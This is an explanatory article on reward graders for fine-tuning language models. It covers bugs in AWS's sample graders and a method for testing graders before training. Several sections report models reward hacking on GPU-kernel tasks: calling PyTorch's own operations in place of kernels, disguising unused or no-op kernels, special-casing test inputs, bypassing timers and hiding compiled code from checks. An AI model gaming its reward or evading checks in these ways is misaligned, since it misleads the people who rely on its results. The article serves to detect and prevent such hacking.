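AWS's example of a judge in use has such a gap. For a company in the legal industry, AWS trained Nova 2 Lite to comment on risky contract clauses, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The judge scored each comment from 1 to 5 on three points: whether it quoted the contract and raised a relevant issue, whether the company's guidelines supported it, and whether the recommended action was useful. The reward was the average score across all comments.

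This average doesn't count missed problems. If a contract has ten bad clauses, a model that flags one perfectly scores the same as a model that flags all ten perfectly, and higher than a model that flags one perfectly and adds nine weaker comments. The trained model scored 4.33, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But that evaluation used only each model's best comment on a contract, so it wouldn't show whether training had taught the model to make fewer comments to keep its average high.

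### Reading the published GSM8K graders

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school word problems, each with a single number as its answer. AWS uses it in several tutorials. Tracing AWS's published code by hand revealed the bugs described below, which AWS doesn't report.

The grader in the Bedrock walkthrough reads the reference answer from a field called `text` and takes the number after the marker `####`. Neither of the walkthrough's two data samples has that field. One stores the answer as `{"answer": "72"}`, so the grader uses an empty string as the correct answer. The other stores the plain text `#### 18`, which has no named fields, so the code crashes. Bedrock's manual shows a third format, with the reference answer inside `metadata`, which this grader wouldn't read either.

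AWS's own training data must have matched the code, because the model earned rewards from the start. A customer who copied the first data sample and the grader might get the same score for every answer. The walkthrough leaves the final comparison to a separate function in its code repository. Every answer gets 0 if that function requires an exact match, or full marks if it only checks whether the answer contains the reference.

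AWS's *Overcoming reward signal challenges* (2026) prints a complete grader for the same problems, used on SageMaker to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. An answer earns 0.5 for a line that reads "The final answer is" followed by digits, and 1 more if the extracted number is within 0.001 of the reference. This line does the extraction:

```python
match = re.search(r'.*?([\d,]+(?:\.\d+)?)', completion)
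```

The pattern finds the first digits or comma anywhere in the text, although the result normally comes last. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, which makes 72. The grader would score these answers as follows, assuming each puts its last sentence on a new line in the required format:

| Model's answer | Correct? | What the grader extracts | Reward |
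|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. The final answer is 72 | Yes | 48 | 0.5 |
| In May, she sold 24, which makes 72. The final answer is 72 | Yes | a comma | 0.5 |
| 48 × 2 = 96. The final answer is 96 | No | 48 | 0.5 |
| 72 + 36 = 108. The final answer is 108 | No | 72 | 1.5 |
| The final answer is 72 | Yes | 72 | 1.5 |

The grader gives the first and third answers the same score, and the fourth full marks. It also favors answers that skip the working, which a small model probably needs to get the sum right.

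AWS's prompt for this task includes eight worked solutions for the model to imitate. All eight are correct, but the printed grader would give each a 0 for correctness. In seven, a comma comes before the first number. In the eighth, the first number is 20, the number of pages Sarah reads per day, but the answer is 12 days.

AWS reports that accuracy on 100 test problems rose from 11 to 41 percent. That gain is hard to explain with the printed pattern, so AWS may have run different code. The format reward may also have raised the score, if the test missed correct answers in an unexpected layout.

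Other samples create false positives by falling back on a looser search for an answer. One grader in the Lambda guide labels text as positive, negative or neutral. It reads the model's last boxed answer. If there is none, it checks for the words "positive", "negative" and "neutral" in that order and stops at the first it finds. An unboxed "Not positive at all, clearly negative" therefore counts as "positive", and so does any unboxed answer that names all three labels.

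A judge-based sample in AWS's *您的 Amazon 环境中的自定义奖励函数*, the Chinese edition of its manual page on custom reward functions, crashes on the first answer it tries to score. It passes an argument called `method` to a function that doesn't accept it. Fixing this would expose a second bug. When the model gives no boxed answer, the code sends the judge 0.0 instead, so the model could earn full marks by leaving out the box on any problem whose answer is zero.

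These are teaching examples, and AWS tells customers to adapt and test them, but someone writing a grader for the first time may well start by copying one.

### What the rising reward shows

In the Bedrock walkthrough, the average reward rose from about 0.56 to between 0.85 and 0.97 by the middle of a 67-step run, while the answers became shorter. At step 4, the average reward was 0.4375 and the average length was 519.09375 tokens. An average length ending in .09375 requires a multiple of 32 answers, so the grader probably accepted 14 out of 32. The later rewards would then correspond to about 27 to 31 accepted answers. The overall rise is too large to be chance, but differences between neighboring steps mean little.

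AWS's April 2026 best-practices guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, describes another GSM8K run. The training reward rose from roughly 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9, and the reward on separate validation problems leveled off around 0.88. AWS takes this as a sign that the model was generalizing rather than memorizing. That seems right, but like Microsoft's comparison of the two averages, comparing these rewards can't reveal a bug in the grader, because the same grader scored both sets.

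Much of the gain may still be real, since a wrong method rarely produces exactly the right number. But some of it could come from the model learning where to put the number. The prompt asks for the result in a box, and a grader that checked only the box would reject correct answers written elsewhere. A customer could test for this by reading a few dozen answers that scored 0 in the first training steps.

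### A scorer that always returned the same value

AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) documents a serious grader bug in one of AWS's own runs, which trained Nova 2 Lite to ask questions before writing code. Nova Forge is a subscription service for more advanced customization. The grader ran in a container in the customer's environment because conversations with many turns can outlast Lambda's 15-minute limit.

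The model received one of 500 vaguely worded programming tasks. A simulated user knew the full requirements and revealed a detail only when asked. The reward had four parts. Passing hidden tests had the highest weight, 1.0, and asking before coding had a weight of 0.6. The other two parts penalized the model for guessing immediately and for repeating itself.

During training, the share of conversations in which the model asked a question rose from about 34 to 96 percent, but its code barely improved. The correctness scorer had returned the same value for every rollout. Because scores did not differ within a group, correctness had no effect on training, and the model could get the highest reward by asking a question and then submitting any code. AWS says the usual cause of identical scores is a test program that never runs the model's code, for example because it looks for a function under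 the wrong name.

The total reward still varied and rose because the other parts worked. AWS now recommends tracking how much each part varies within a group. If a part's variation stays near zero, that part isn't affecting training, whatever its weight.

An earlier version of the reward had failed differently, with the model learning to guess on the first turn. That version gave credit for asking questions only if the final code passed, which almost never happened, and it gave extra credit for short conversations.

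### Amazon's advice and what the service enforces

To prevent reward hacking, AWS advises customers to score several dimensions, such as correctness, faithfulness to the input, safety, format and conciseness. This makes it harder to earn full marks with one trick, but a wrong answer can still get partial credit, as with the four invoice fields. AWS's best-practice guide suggests that partly correct reasoning with a wrong final answer might earn 0.8, which leaves only a fifth of the reward for getting the answer right.

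AWS also recommends starting with 100 to 200 examples. With eight answers to each, that gives 800 to 1,600 rollouts, enough to expose a function that crashes or a score that never changes. A false positive that occurs once in a thousand answers would appear once or twice, and somebody would have to read that answer to notice it.

The third piece of advice is to watch how the rewards are distributed. AWS provides ready-made queries for CloudWatch, its logging service, that count scores in bands of 0.1 and list the answers that scored 0. The list helps customers find correct answers that the grader rejected. To find wrong answers that the grader accepted, they would have to change the query to list the highest-scoring answers and read those.

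Bedrock handles the mechanical checks. It validates the format of the training file, supports between 100 and 10,000 examples and filters out prompts that are too long. By default, it also stops training when validation results level off, though they may not level off if the model is exploiting a bug. The customer has to choose the dimensions, run the pilot, read the answers and compare the scores with human ratings. Under AWS's guide to model judges, customers are also responsible for securing the function's code, setting its permissions and configuring its logs.

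### Permissions, logs and versions

The training service needs permission to call the grader function, and the function needs permission to write logs and to call a judge model if it uses one. AWS recommends limiting the judge permission to the specific model used. Limiting permissions matters more if the grader runs code written by the model being trained, because that code might otherwise use the function's access to company data.

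The Nova Forge example runs such code in a separate process without credentials. It also labels the real test results with a random string, so that the model's code can't print a fake result. But the example writes the model's code, the hidden tests and this marker into the same file, so the code could open the file and copy the marker, which AWS's comment calls "unforgeable". The tests and the final count would be safer in a process that the model's code can't read.

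A useful log records the answer, each part of the score and the version of the grader for every rollout. AWS's sample grader prints the whole training example and then the score as a line of text, so a customer would have to log the scores as named fields to use the ready-made queries. Printing the whole example also copies the training data into the logs, which may be a problem if the data are customers' invoices.

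AWS's *RFT evaluation* advises customers to track versions of both the reward function and the model. On OpenAI's service, the job definition includes the grader's code, but a Bedrock job contains only the function's address. In Lambda, an address without a version number points to the newest code, so if a programmer edits the function during a run, a different grader will probably score later answers. A stricter version might lower the average reward from 0.80 to 0.65 even though the model hadn't changed, and the reward curve would make the model appear to have got worse.

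Lambda users can also publish a numbered version of a function, which later edits don't affect. AWS did this for the contract grader, though it said the purpose was to keep response times steady. Scores can still change if something outside the function, such as a judge model or database, changes during the run.

If a customer fixes a bug in the grader function halfway through a job and lets the job continue, the model's weights will already reflect the faulty rewards, and the reward curve will mix scores from two graders. Starting a new job from the original model, with a newly published version of the grader, costs more but avoids both problems.

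## Predibase and Makora, whose models were paid for GPU code they had not written

A grader on Amazon Bedrock can both read a program's text and run it. Writing code for graphics processors (GPUs) looks like an ideal task for such a grader. A GPU kernel is a small program that the processor runs in thousands of parallel copies, each on its own slice of the data. Many AI developers work in PyTorch, a Python library with ready-made kernels for common operations such as matrix multiplication. A custom kernel can be faster, for example by doing several operations in one pass over the data, but few programmers can write a good one. Triton, a language based on Python, makes kernels easier to write.

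The customer already has PyTorch code that gives the right result, so a grader can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time both. However, these measurements don't show whether the new version computes the result with its own kernel. A program that calls PyTorch's own operation also returns the right output reasonably fast, and it is much easier to write than a kernel.

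### Predibase's thirteen functions

In early 2025, Predibase, whose training service Runloop used for its Stripe model, trained a model to turn PyTorch functions into Triton kernels. The training used GRPO and only 13 functions, each with its own test inputs. The grader gave each answer up to 1 point for format, 1 for running without crashing, and up to 1 for correctness, depending on how many test outputs matched PyTorch's.

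The code below is a shortened version of a correct answer from Predibase's *RFT in Action*, a demonstration of a later run. The function, LeakyReLU, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

```python
@triton.jit
def kernel(x_ptr, y_ptr, N, slope, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    x = tl.load(x_ptr + i, mask=i < N)
    tl.store(y_ptr + i, tl.where(x >= 0, x, x * slope), mask=i < N)

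def leaky_relu(x, slope=0.01):
    y = torch.empty_like(x)
    kernel[(triton.cdiv(x.numel(), 1024),)](x, y, x.numel(), slope, BLOCK=1024)
    return y
```

Each copy of the kernel loads 1,024 numbers, changes the negative ones and stores the results. The second function, the entry point, sets aside memory for the output and launches the kernel.

Early in training, the model learned to avoid writing the kernel. When asked for a kernel that adds up numbers, it returned the result of `torch.sum()`, PyTorch's own operation. The prompt included an instruction against this, but the grader checked only the output, which was correct.

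Predibase fixed this by running each answer a second time with the generated kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the output stayed the same, the kernel had contributed nothing, and the grader gave the answer 0 for correctness. This test needs no list of forbidden PyTorch functions, and it works no matter how the code hides a PyTorch call, as long as the output doesn't depend on the kernel.

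The 0 seems to have replaced only the correctness reward. If so, a hacked answer could still earn 2 points in total for format and for running. An honest attempt that crashed would earn at most 1, and one that ran but gave wrong results at most 2. A model that couldn't yet write a working kernel would therefore lose no reward by calling `torch.sum()`. The call would be at a disadvantage only once some answers in the group earned the correctness reward.

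Predibase reports that the hacking stopped after the fix. Over about 5,000 training steps, accuracy on held-out examples rose from near zero to about 40 percent, counting only kernels that passed every test. Predibase doesn't say how many examples it held out or how often the model had cheated before the fix. With 13 functions and 5,000 steps, each function came up at least 385 times on average, which gave the model many chances to stumble on a flaw in the grader.

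The later run used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and added a reward for speed. At epoch 10, answers for one function, a cosine similarity loss, averaged 0 for correctness but 1.70 in total, because they earned rewards for their format and for running. Predibase still noted "tendencies toward reward hacking" at that stage, including code that bypassed the kernel. The LeakyReLU kernel above was correct but slower than PyTorch, so it earned no reward for speed.

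### When the do-nothing test gives the wrong answer

The line `torch.empty_like(x)` in the example reserves memory without clearing it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which describes safeguards for agents that write kernels, warns that this memory can still hold the output of the reference code that ran just before. A kernel that writes nothing can then pass a comparison with that output.

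Leftover data can make the do-nothing test wrong in both directions. Suppose the LeakyReLU kernel does compute its output, but on the second run its output memory already contains the correct numbers from an earlier run. The output appears unchanged, and the working kernel scores 0. A kernel that writes nothing might have the correct numbers in its output memory on the first run and different ones on the second. The output changes, so the test wrongly counts the kernel as having done the work.

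Clearing the memory before each run would prevent both errors. Predibase's format reward gave partial credit for output memory filled with zeros. This would also have helped, although Predibase doesn't say that is why it gave the credit.

### What Makora's reward paid for

Makora, which builds AI agents that write GPU kernels, trained a much stronger model, GPT-5, on the same kind of task. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company fine-tuned it on 1,000 problems drawn from public PyTorch code. Makora's grader sends each answer to a queue of Nvidia H100 GPUs. A Python grader on OpenAI's machines couldn't do this because it has no network access.

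The grader first compiles the kernel, then checks that its outputs are within 0.001 of the reference, and finally times it over 100 runs. A kernel that fails to compile or gives a wrong output earns 0. A correct one earns:

reward = σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The 1 is for correctness. The speedup is the running time of code generated by TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, divided by the kernel's running time, so a speedup of 0.5 means the kernel takes twice as long as the compiler's code. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

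| Answer | Speedup | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | none | 0 |
| Honest kernel, half the compiler's speed | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Honest kernel, slightly slower than the compiler's code | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Call to PyTorch's existing operation | about 1 | 0.55 |
| Honest kernel, twice the compiler's speed | 2 | 0.77 |

The fourth row assumes that no defense is in place and that the compiler can't improve on the existing operation. The second assumption is plausible for a single large operation that experts have already optimized.

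Without a defense, calling the existing operation earns a higher reward than writing any kernel slower than the compiler's code. It is also more reliable, since GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel for 43.7 percent of the test problems before training. At that rate, genuine attempts at half the speed of the compiler's code would earn about 0.19 on average, roughly a third of what the hack earns every time.

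Training can even penalize correct work. Suppose four of eight answers cheat by calling the existing operation, and the other four are genuine kernels that run at half its speed. GRPO gives each cheating answer an advantage of +1 and each genuine kernel −1, so the update makes genuine kernels less likely.

Changing the 1.8 wouldn't help. A larger value leaves more room to reward very fast kernels, but σ always gives the higher score to the faster of two accepted answers. The grader has to detect the hack to avoid rewarding it.

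### Six ways to avoid writing a kernel

Tehrani and colleagues observed six types of hack. In three of them, PyTorch does all the work and no custom kernel runs:

- **Baseline kernel:** The code calls the operation it was supposed to replace. For example, `self.lstm(x, (h0, c0))` runs PyTorch's own version of an LSTM, a type of neural network layer.
- **Forgotten kernel:** The code defines a kernel but never calls it.
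- **Ghost optimization:** The code appears to choose between PyTorch and a custom kernel, but the condition, such as `if self._ext is None`, always selects PyTorch.

In the other three, a kernel runs but contributes nothing useful:

- **Unused output:** The code stores the kernel's result in a variable such as `fc_output`, then returns something else.
- **Identity kernel:** PyTorch computes the result and the kernel merely copies it, as in `return triton_copy(output)`.
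- **No-op kernel:** The kernel does arithmetic that changes nothing, such as adding zeros with `triton_add(x, zeros)` or multiplying by ones.

A useless kernel takes time to run, which slightly lowers the speed reward. Including one helps the model earn reward only if the grader requires a kernel. The model may have learned these disguises after simpler hacks stopped earning reward, or it may have been complying only superficially with the prompt's request for a kernel. The paper doesn't report when each type of hack first appeared.

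### Makora's two defenses

The first defense is reachability analysis, which examines the code without running it. The grader parses the code and finds every function marked as a kernel. It then collects every name used at the entry point, looks up the definitions of those names, and repeats the process on each definition until it finds no new names. If none of the collected names is a kernel, the reward is 0.

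This analysis takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but code passes if it refers to just one kernel, even if that line never runs or its result doesn't matter. A program with five operations passes if it uses a kernel for only the most trivial one.

Code that passes goes to the second defense, a model judge. Tehrani and colleagues gave GPT-5 a list of known hacks to look for, plus a label, `unknown_category`, for suspicious answers that matched nothing on the list. Unlike reachability analysis, the judge can consider what the code does, but it can also make mistakes, and the paper doesn't report its error rate.

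The table below adds Predibase's do-nothing test for comparison. Its entries are inferred from the published descriptions and code samples, since neither company tested these combinations.

| Hack | Do-nothing replacement | Reachability analysis | GPT-5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Catches | Catches, unless the code also refers to a kernel | Should catch |
| Forgotten kernel | Catches | Catches | Not needed |
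| Ghost optimization | Catches | Misses | Should catch if it recognizes that the condition never changes |
| Unused output | Catches | Misses | Should catch |
| Identity kernel | Usually misses | Misses | Should catch |
| No-op kernel | Usually misses | Misses | Should catch |

The do-nothing test usually misses identity and no-op kernels because the output depends on them. If `triton_copy` does nothing, PyTorch's correct result never reaches the memory that the program returns, so the output changes and the kernel passes. The test would catch a useless kernel that writes its result back over its own input, because the correct numbers would already be in place.

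On this analysis, Makora relies on the judge alone to catch four of the six hacks. Adding the do-nothing test would leave only identity and no-op kernels for the judge to catch, but it would require running each answer once more.

None of the three defenses deals well with a kernel that does only a small part of the work. If PyTorch performs a large convolution and a Triton kernel adds one number to each result, the kernel is reachable and the output depends on it. Whether the judge should reject this answer depends on what the customer wanted.

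### What Makora's results show

After training, GPT-5 wrote correct kernels for 77.0 percent of the 264 test problems in a single attempt, up from 43.7 percent. Its kernels were faster than the compiler's code on 21.8 percent of the problems, up from 14.8 percent. The average speedup among correct kernels rose from 0.73 to 0.81, so a typical kernel was still slower than the compiler's. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the small gain in speed partly to the shift of 1.8 and partly to the harder problems that the model could now solve.

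The test problems came from an extended version of KernelBench, a public benchmark. Makora removed some of the original problems because a program could solve them by filling the output with a constant or doing nothing. Removing them makes the results more credible, because checking the code cannot fix a task that takes no work to solve correctly.

The paper doesn't measure how often each hack occurred before or after training, and it reports no training run without the defenses, so it can't show how much they contributed to the gain. It also doesn't specify whether hacked answers counted as incorrect in the 43.7 and 77.0 percent figures. If they did, part of the improvement could come from the model hacking less often rather than writing better kernels.

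Makora also stores each evaluation result and reuses it when the model produces the same code again, ignoring comments and formatting. Over three weeks, this covered about 16 percent of evaluations and saved 227.6 hours. But if the stored result includes the judge's verdict, a mistaken approval that might have been random is repeated every time the model produces that code, so training reinforces the error.

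A tool that Makora gives the model for checking draft kernels raises a similar concern. When the tool detects a hack, it returns an explanation of why the draft was flagged and how to avoid the problem. Makora has so far used the tool only after training but plans to use it during training too. The explanations could help the model write kernels without hacks or learn which disguises escape detection.

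### Training with and without a hacking check

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month as Makora's, includes the experiment that Makora's lacks. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write Triton kernels with and without a hacking check, keeping the other settings the same. They had first taught the model the basics with examples from GPT-5. During training, it had up to three turns to improve each kernel.

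Their environment, KernelGym, runs the code and records which Triton kernels the GPU executes. If none runs, it marks the answer incorrect. A kernel in a branch that never runs leaves no record, so this check catches ghost optimizations, which reachability analysis misses.

KernelGym runs each answer in two modes, training and evaluation, because of a hack that Liu and colleagues had seen. A PyTorch model has a setting for whether it is being trained or used, and some operations behave differently in each mode. The hacked code checked this setting and skipped the real computation in training mode, which is the default, so it looked very fast.

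Liu and colleagues evaluated both runs with the check switched on, so hacks earned no credit in either. The model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the model trained with it kept improving for much longer. This is good evidence that training with the check made the model better at the task, and didn't merely lower its score by rejecting hacks.

Liu and colleagues report that the share of hacked answers from their larger 14B model on KernelBench's second level fell from about 20 percent at the start of training to about 3 percent. These figures probably count only the hacks that KernelGym can detect. An identity kernel leaves a record like any other kernel, so it could pass the training check and also be missed in the final count.

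### Correct kernels that hardly matter

Even with the check, many kernels did little. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation, which took 0.014 percent of the GPU's running time, and left everything else to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. The kernel does real work, so this isn't quite a hack, but it earns nearly the full reward for correctness and ordinary speed.

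They responded by adding the kernels' share of the GPU's running time to the reward. For a correct answer, this gives:

reward = 1 + speedup + share of GPU time spent in generated kernels

They also dropped answers with a share below 0.3 from the training data, keeping all those above 0.4 and some in between. With these changes and another that stabilized training, the 8B model wrote kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch in 20.0 percent of cases on the second level, up from 5.6 percent before reinforcement learning.

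A slow, useless kernel can raise the share without lowering the sum of the share and the speedup, although Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term stops the model from using such kernels to raise the share. Suppose PyTorch does all the real work in the same time as the reference, and the code adds a useless kernel that takes *t* times as long. The speedup falls to 1/(1 + *t*) and the share rises to *t*/(1 + *t*), so the two still add up to 1. If the useless kernel takes up more than 40 percent of the total time, it also keeps the answer in the training data. Liu and colleagues don't report that the model did this, and the improvement in real speed suggests that it mostly didn't.

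### TritonRL's layered checks

Researchers at Amazon addressed the same problem with a series of checks. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, trained Qwen3-8B with a grader that requires an answer to pass all of the following:

- **Syntax:** The code contains a function marked as a Triton kernel.
- **Functionality:** A rule-based check confirms that the code calls the kernel and looks for PyTorch operations that do the work instead. A model judge, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, then looks for subtler evasions.
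- **Compilation:** The code compiles.
- **Correctness:** The output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs.

The grader multiplies the results, so failing any check reduces the reward to 0. This avoids the partial credit that Predibase's grader could give a hacked answer. The grader also caps the speedup at 2, which limits how much a timing error or an undetected hack can earn.

The judge's instructions, which Woo and colleagues published in full, forbid leaving any core computation to PyTorch, copying data without changing it, and omitting a required step. One of their examples shows that a line calling a kernel is little evidence that the kernel does anything useful. The code runs PyTorch's 3D convolution, then uses a Triton kernel to add a bias (a fixed number for each output channel) if the layer has one. By default the layer has no bias, so the kernel never runs and PyTorch alone produces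 the correct answer. If there is a bias, PyTorch has already added it, so the kernel adds it a second time and the answer is wrong.

Woo and colleagues evaluated several models with and without the functionality check. The figures are the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts. Each Level 1 task is a single operation, and each Level 2 task combines several.

| Model | Level 1, with check | Level 1, without | Level 2, with check | Level 2, without |
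|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 57 | 87 | 1 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 | 63 | 73 | 14 | 65 |
| TritonRL, first taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 81 | 23 | 77 |
| TritonRL, first taught by gpt-oss-120b, with varied input shapes | 88 | 88 | 28 | 37 |

AutoTriton is an 8B model that other researchers trained with a reward for correct output and a simple syntax check. Almost all of its apparent successes on Level 2 fail the functionality check. Predibase advertised its service in March 2025 with a similar benchmark comparison. According to Predibase's *The First Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Platform for LLMs* (2025), its model wrote three times as many correct kernels as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Predibase didn't say in the announcement whether that comparison excluded hacked answers.

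AutoTriton's training seems to have made the problem worse. Woo and colleagues report that its base model produced at least one valid answer, one that passed the syntax and functionality checks, on 49 percent of Level 2 tasks before the training and 11 percent after. When they trained the same base model with their own method, the figure was 86 percent. The two methods also used different data, so the grader may not explain the whole difference.

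TritonRL's Level 2 results show how much the starting point matters. Before reinforcement learning, the model taught by DeepSeek-R1 solved 67 percent of Level 2 tasks without the functionality check and 13 percent with it, a gap of 54 points. Afterward, it solved 77 percent without the check and 23 percent with it, the same gap. The model taught by gpt-oss-120b started with a gap of 12 points. The reinforcement learning used only Level 1 tasks, and the functionality check used there apparently did little to discourage shortcuts on harder tasks.

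### When the prompt permits what the judge forbids

Some of the Level 2 failures may not be hacks. The evaluation prompt published by Woo and colleagues allows the model to replace some operations with Triton kernels and "leave others unchanged", but the judge's instructions count any core computation left to PyTorch as cheating. A model can therefore follow the prompt and still fail the check, which is a false negative by the prompt's rules.

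The disagreement over what counts as a hack also affects comparisons between papers. Liu and colleagues found about 10 percent hacked answers from AutoTriton on Level 1, while Woo and colleagues' figures fall by 30 points after their check. The first measure counts individual answers, and the second counts tasks solved in ten attempts. Liu and colleagues also accept answers that run a kernel for part of the work, which Woo and colleagues may reject.

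The practical answer for customers is to put the same requirement in both the prompt and the grader. Predibase later made its prompt clearer by instructing the model to put all computation inside the kernel and none in the entry point.

Woo and colleagues also tested their judge, which other papers here did not. Measured against labels from Claude Opus 4.5, its false positive and false negative rates were both 2.0 percent. They also report single-digit error rates against human experts, but the experts checked only 22 kernels, so one or two mistakes would change those rates a lot.

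### Shortcuts through the inputs, the clock and the source code

Other hacks exploit the measurements. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes one by GPT-5.5 on a task to implement ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The test generated only positive inputs, so the correct output was always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the input unchanged if it had the shape used in the test, and ran a real kernel for other shapes. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup, the highest of any answer.

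Reachability analysis would accept this code because it refers to a working kernel. The do-nothing test and KernelGym's record of executed kernels would both catch it, since no kernel runs on the test input. Without these checks, Makora's formula would give it almost exactly 1, the maximum. The simplest fix is to include negative numbers in the test, which would make the shortcut return wrong results.

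Agents can also exploit speed measurements. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, reports that agents bypassed the timer or took advantage of its repeated runs of the same code. For example, a program can save its result on the first run and return the saved copy on later ones. The benchmark checks correctness on several random inputs and clears a 256 MB block of fast GPU memory before each timed run. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* adds that agents tried to change PyTorch's numerical precision for the whole process, which can also affect the reference code if it runs in the same process.

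Some submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* hid compiled machine code in their source as a long text string and loaded it at runtime. Neither reachability analysis nor a model judge can determine what such a program computes from its source. KernelGym would probably still reject it, because the hidden code doesn't launch through Triton and so leaves no record of a Triton kernel.

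## Testing a grader before training by feeding it wrong answers

In most of the cases so far, developers learned of a loophole only after a model had used it. A customer can look for loopholes earlier by giving the grader wrong answers and checking that each one scores 0. This needs no GPU, because the grader runs without the model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests graders this way with standard methods for finding bugs in ordinary software.

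### Eight tests for one tool call

In one of Ray's tasks, the model has to call a tool named `schedule_event`. A tool call is a short message that tells other software what to do, usually written in JSON, a text format with named fields. Suppose a user asks for a budget review on March 15, 2027, at 3 p.m. The right answer is:

```json
{"tool": "schedule_event", "title": "Budget review", "start": "2027-03-15T15:00"}
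```

A programmer in a hurry might write this grader, which combines several bugs from Ray's list:

```python
def grade(sample, item):
    found = re.search(r"\{.*\}", sample["output_text"], re.DOTALL)
    call = json.loads(found.group())
    return 1.0 if call.keys() >= {"tool", "title", "start"} else 0.0
```

The code parses everything between the first and last curly bracket as JSON and checks that the three fields exist, but it doesn't check their contents.

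A unit test runs a program on one fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. Eight unit tests for this grader could look like this:

| Model's answer | Expected score | Loose grader's score | Bug that the test can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right call, exactly as above | 1 | 1 | The grader looks in the wrong field and never gives a reward |
| The right call with the fields in another order and the time as `2027-03-15T15:00:00` | 1 | 1 | The grader compares spelling instead of meaning |
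| `start` is 5 a.m. | 0 | 1 | The grader checks that fields exist, but not their values |
| `start` appears twice, first as 5 a.m. and then as 3 p.m. | 0 | 1 | The JSON reader drops one of the two values |
| An extra field, `"invite": "all-staff"` | 0 | 1 | The grader ignores fields it doesn't expect |
| "Here is the call:" and then the right call | 0 | 1 | The grader picks JSON out of other text |
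| Nothing | 0 | Crash | The grader assumes there is something to read |
| `"start": null` | 0 | 1 | The grader ignores the value, or crashes when it tries to read it as a date |

The loose grader passes only the first two tests. This version passes all eight:

```python
def unique(pairs):
    if len(pairs) != len(dict(pairs)):
        raise ValueError("duplicate field")
    return dict(pairs)

def grade(sample, item):
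    want = dict(item["call"])
    want["start"] = datetime.fromisoformat(want["start"])
    try:
        call = json.loads(sample["output_text"], object_pairs_hook=unique)
        call["start"] = datetime.fromisoformat(call["start"])
    except (ValueError, KeyError, TypeError):
        return 0.0
    return float(call == want)
```

The function `unique` has to look for duplicate keys while Python is reading the JSON, because Python otherwise keeps only the last value for each key. Microsoft installs the jsonschema library for its customers' graders, but it checks the data after Python has read it and discarded the duplicates. The two lines that read `item` are outside the `try` block, so a mistake in the training data still causes a visible crash.

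Some of the expected scores depend on how the customer uses the answer. If the customer's software searches the model's output for JSON, an answer with "Here is the call:" before the JSON still works and should score 1. If the software passes the whole output to the calendar, the same answer fails. The customer has to decide which output format is acceptable before writing the test, and should state it in the prompt.

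### Letting a program write the tests

Unit tests cover only the mistakes their author thought of. None of the eight tests includes a wrong tool name, so a grader that ignored the `tool` field could pass them all.

In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule and a library generates many inputs to try to break it. Ray uses Hypothesis, a Python library for this. One rule for the calendar grader could be that changing any value in the correct call brings the score to 0. Another could be that reordering the fields leaves the score at 1.

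The stricter grader breaks one such rule, that changing any one character of the start time should make the call score 0. It still gives `2027-03-15x15:00` a score of 1, because Python's `fromisoformat` function allows any character between the date and the time. The calendar software may well reject that value. Few people would think to write this test by hand, but a library that tries random characters in each position would soon find the problem.

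Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs. Programmers traditionally use it to find crashes, which are easy to recognize. Finding false positives is harder, because somebody has to know whether each altered answer is still right. Ray avoids this problem by using alterations with a known effect, such as changing a value in a tool call, which always makes the call wrong.

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. For five of the eight answers above, the loose calendar grader gives a score of 1 and the stricter grader gives 0, and those are the answers to read first. The method works on unlabeled answers, but it can't find a bug that both versions share.

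### Error rates and what they leave out

Ray calculates several rates from the results. With *N* for the number of answers of each kind, they are:

- false-positive rate = *N*(wrong and accepted) / *N*(wrong)
- false-negative rate = *N*(right and rejected) / *N*(right)
- disagreement rate = *N*(the two graders differ) / *N*(all)
- exploit-candidate rate = *N*(buggy grader accepts, strict grader rejects) / *N*(all)
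- coverage = 1 − *N*(grader can't read the answer) / *N*(all)

A grader that rejects everything has a perfect false-positive rate of 0, so that rate means little on its own. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, use a measure that combines the two kinds of error:

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, and one that accepts every answer or rejects every answer has a *J* of 0. If errors depend only on whether an answer is right, *J* is also the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers, which the training algorithm learns from.

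### The bugs that Ray planted

Ray wrote a buggy and a strict grader for each of three kinds of task: simple arithmetic, tool calls and short Python functions.

The buggy math grader takes the first number anywhere in the text. If the right answer is 12, the response "12 is too low, so the answer is 13" earns the reward. AWS's published GSM8K grader has the same bug, so planting it is realistic. Ray's other math bugs are accepting a number that the model hasn't marked as its final answer, ignoring a second final answer that contradicts the first, and accepting numbers that are only close to the right answer.

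The JSON bugs are mostly the same as those in the loose calendar grader. The buggy version checks that required fields are present but doesn't check their values, ignores extra and duplicate fields, and extracts JSON from surrounding text.

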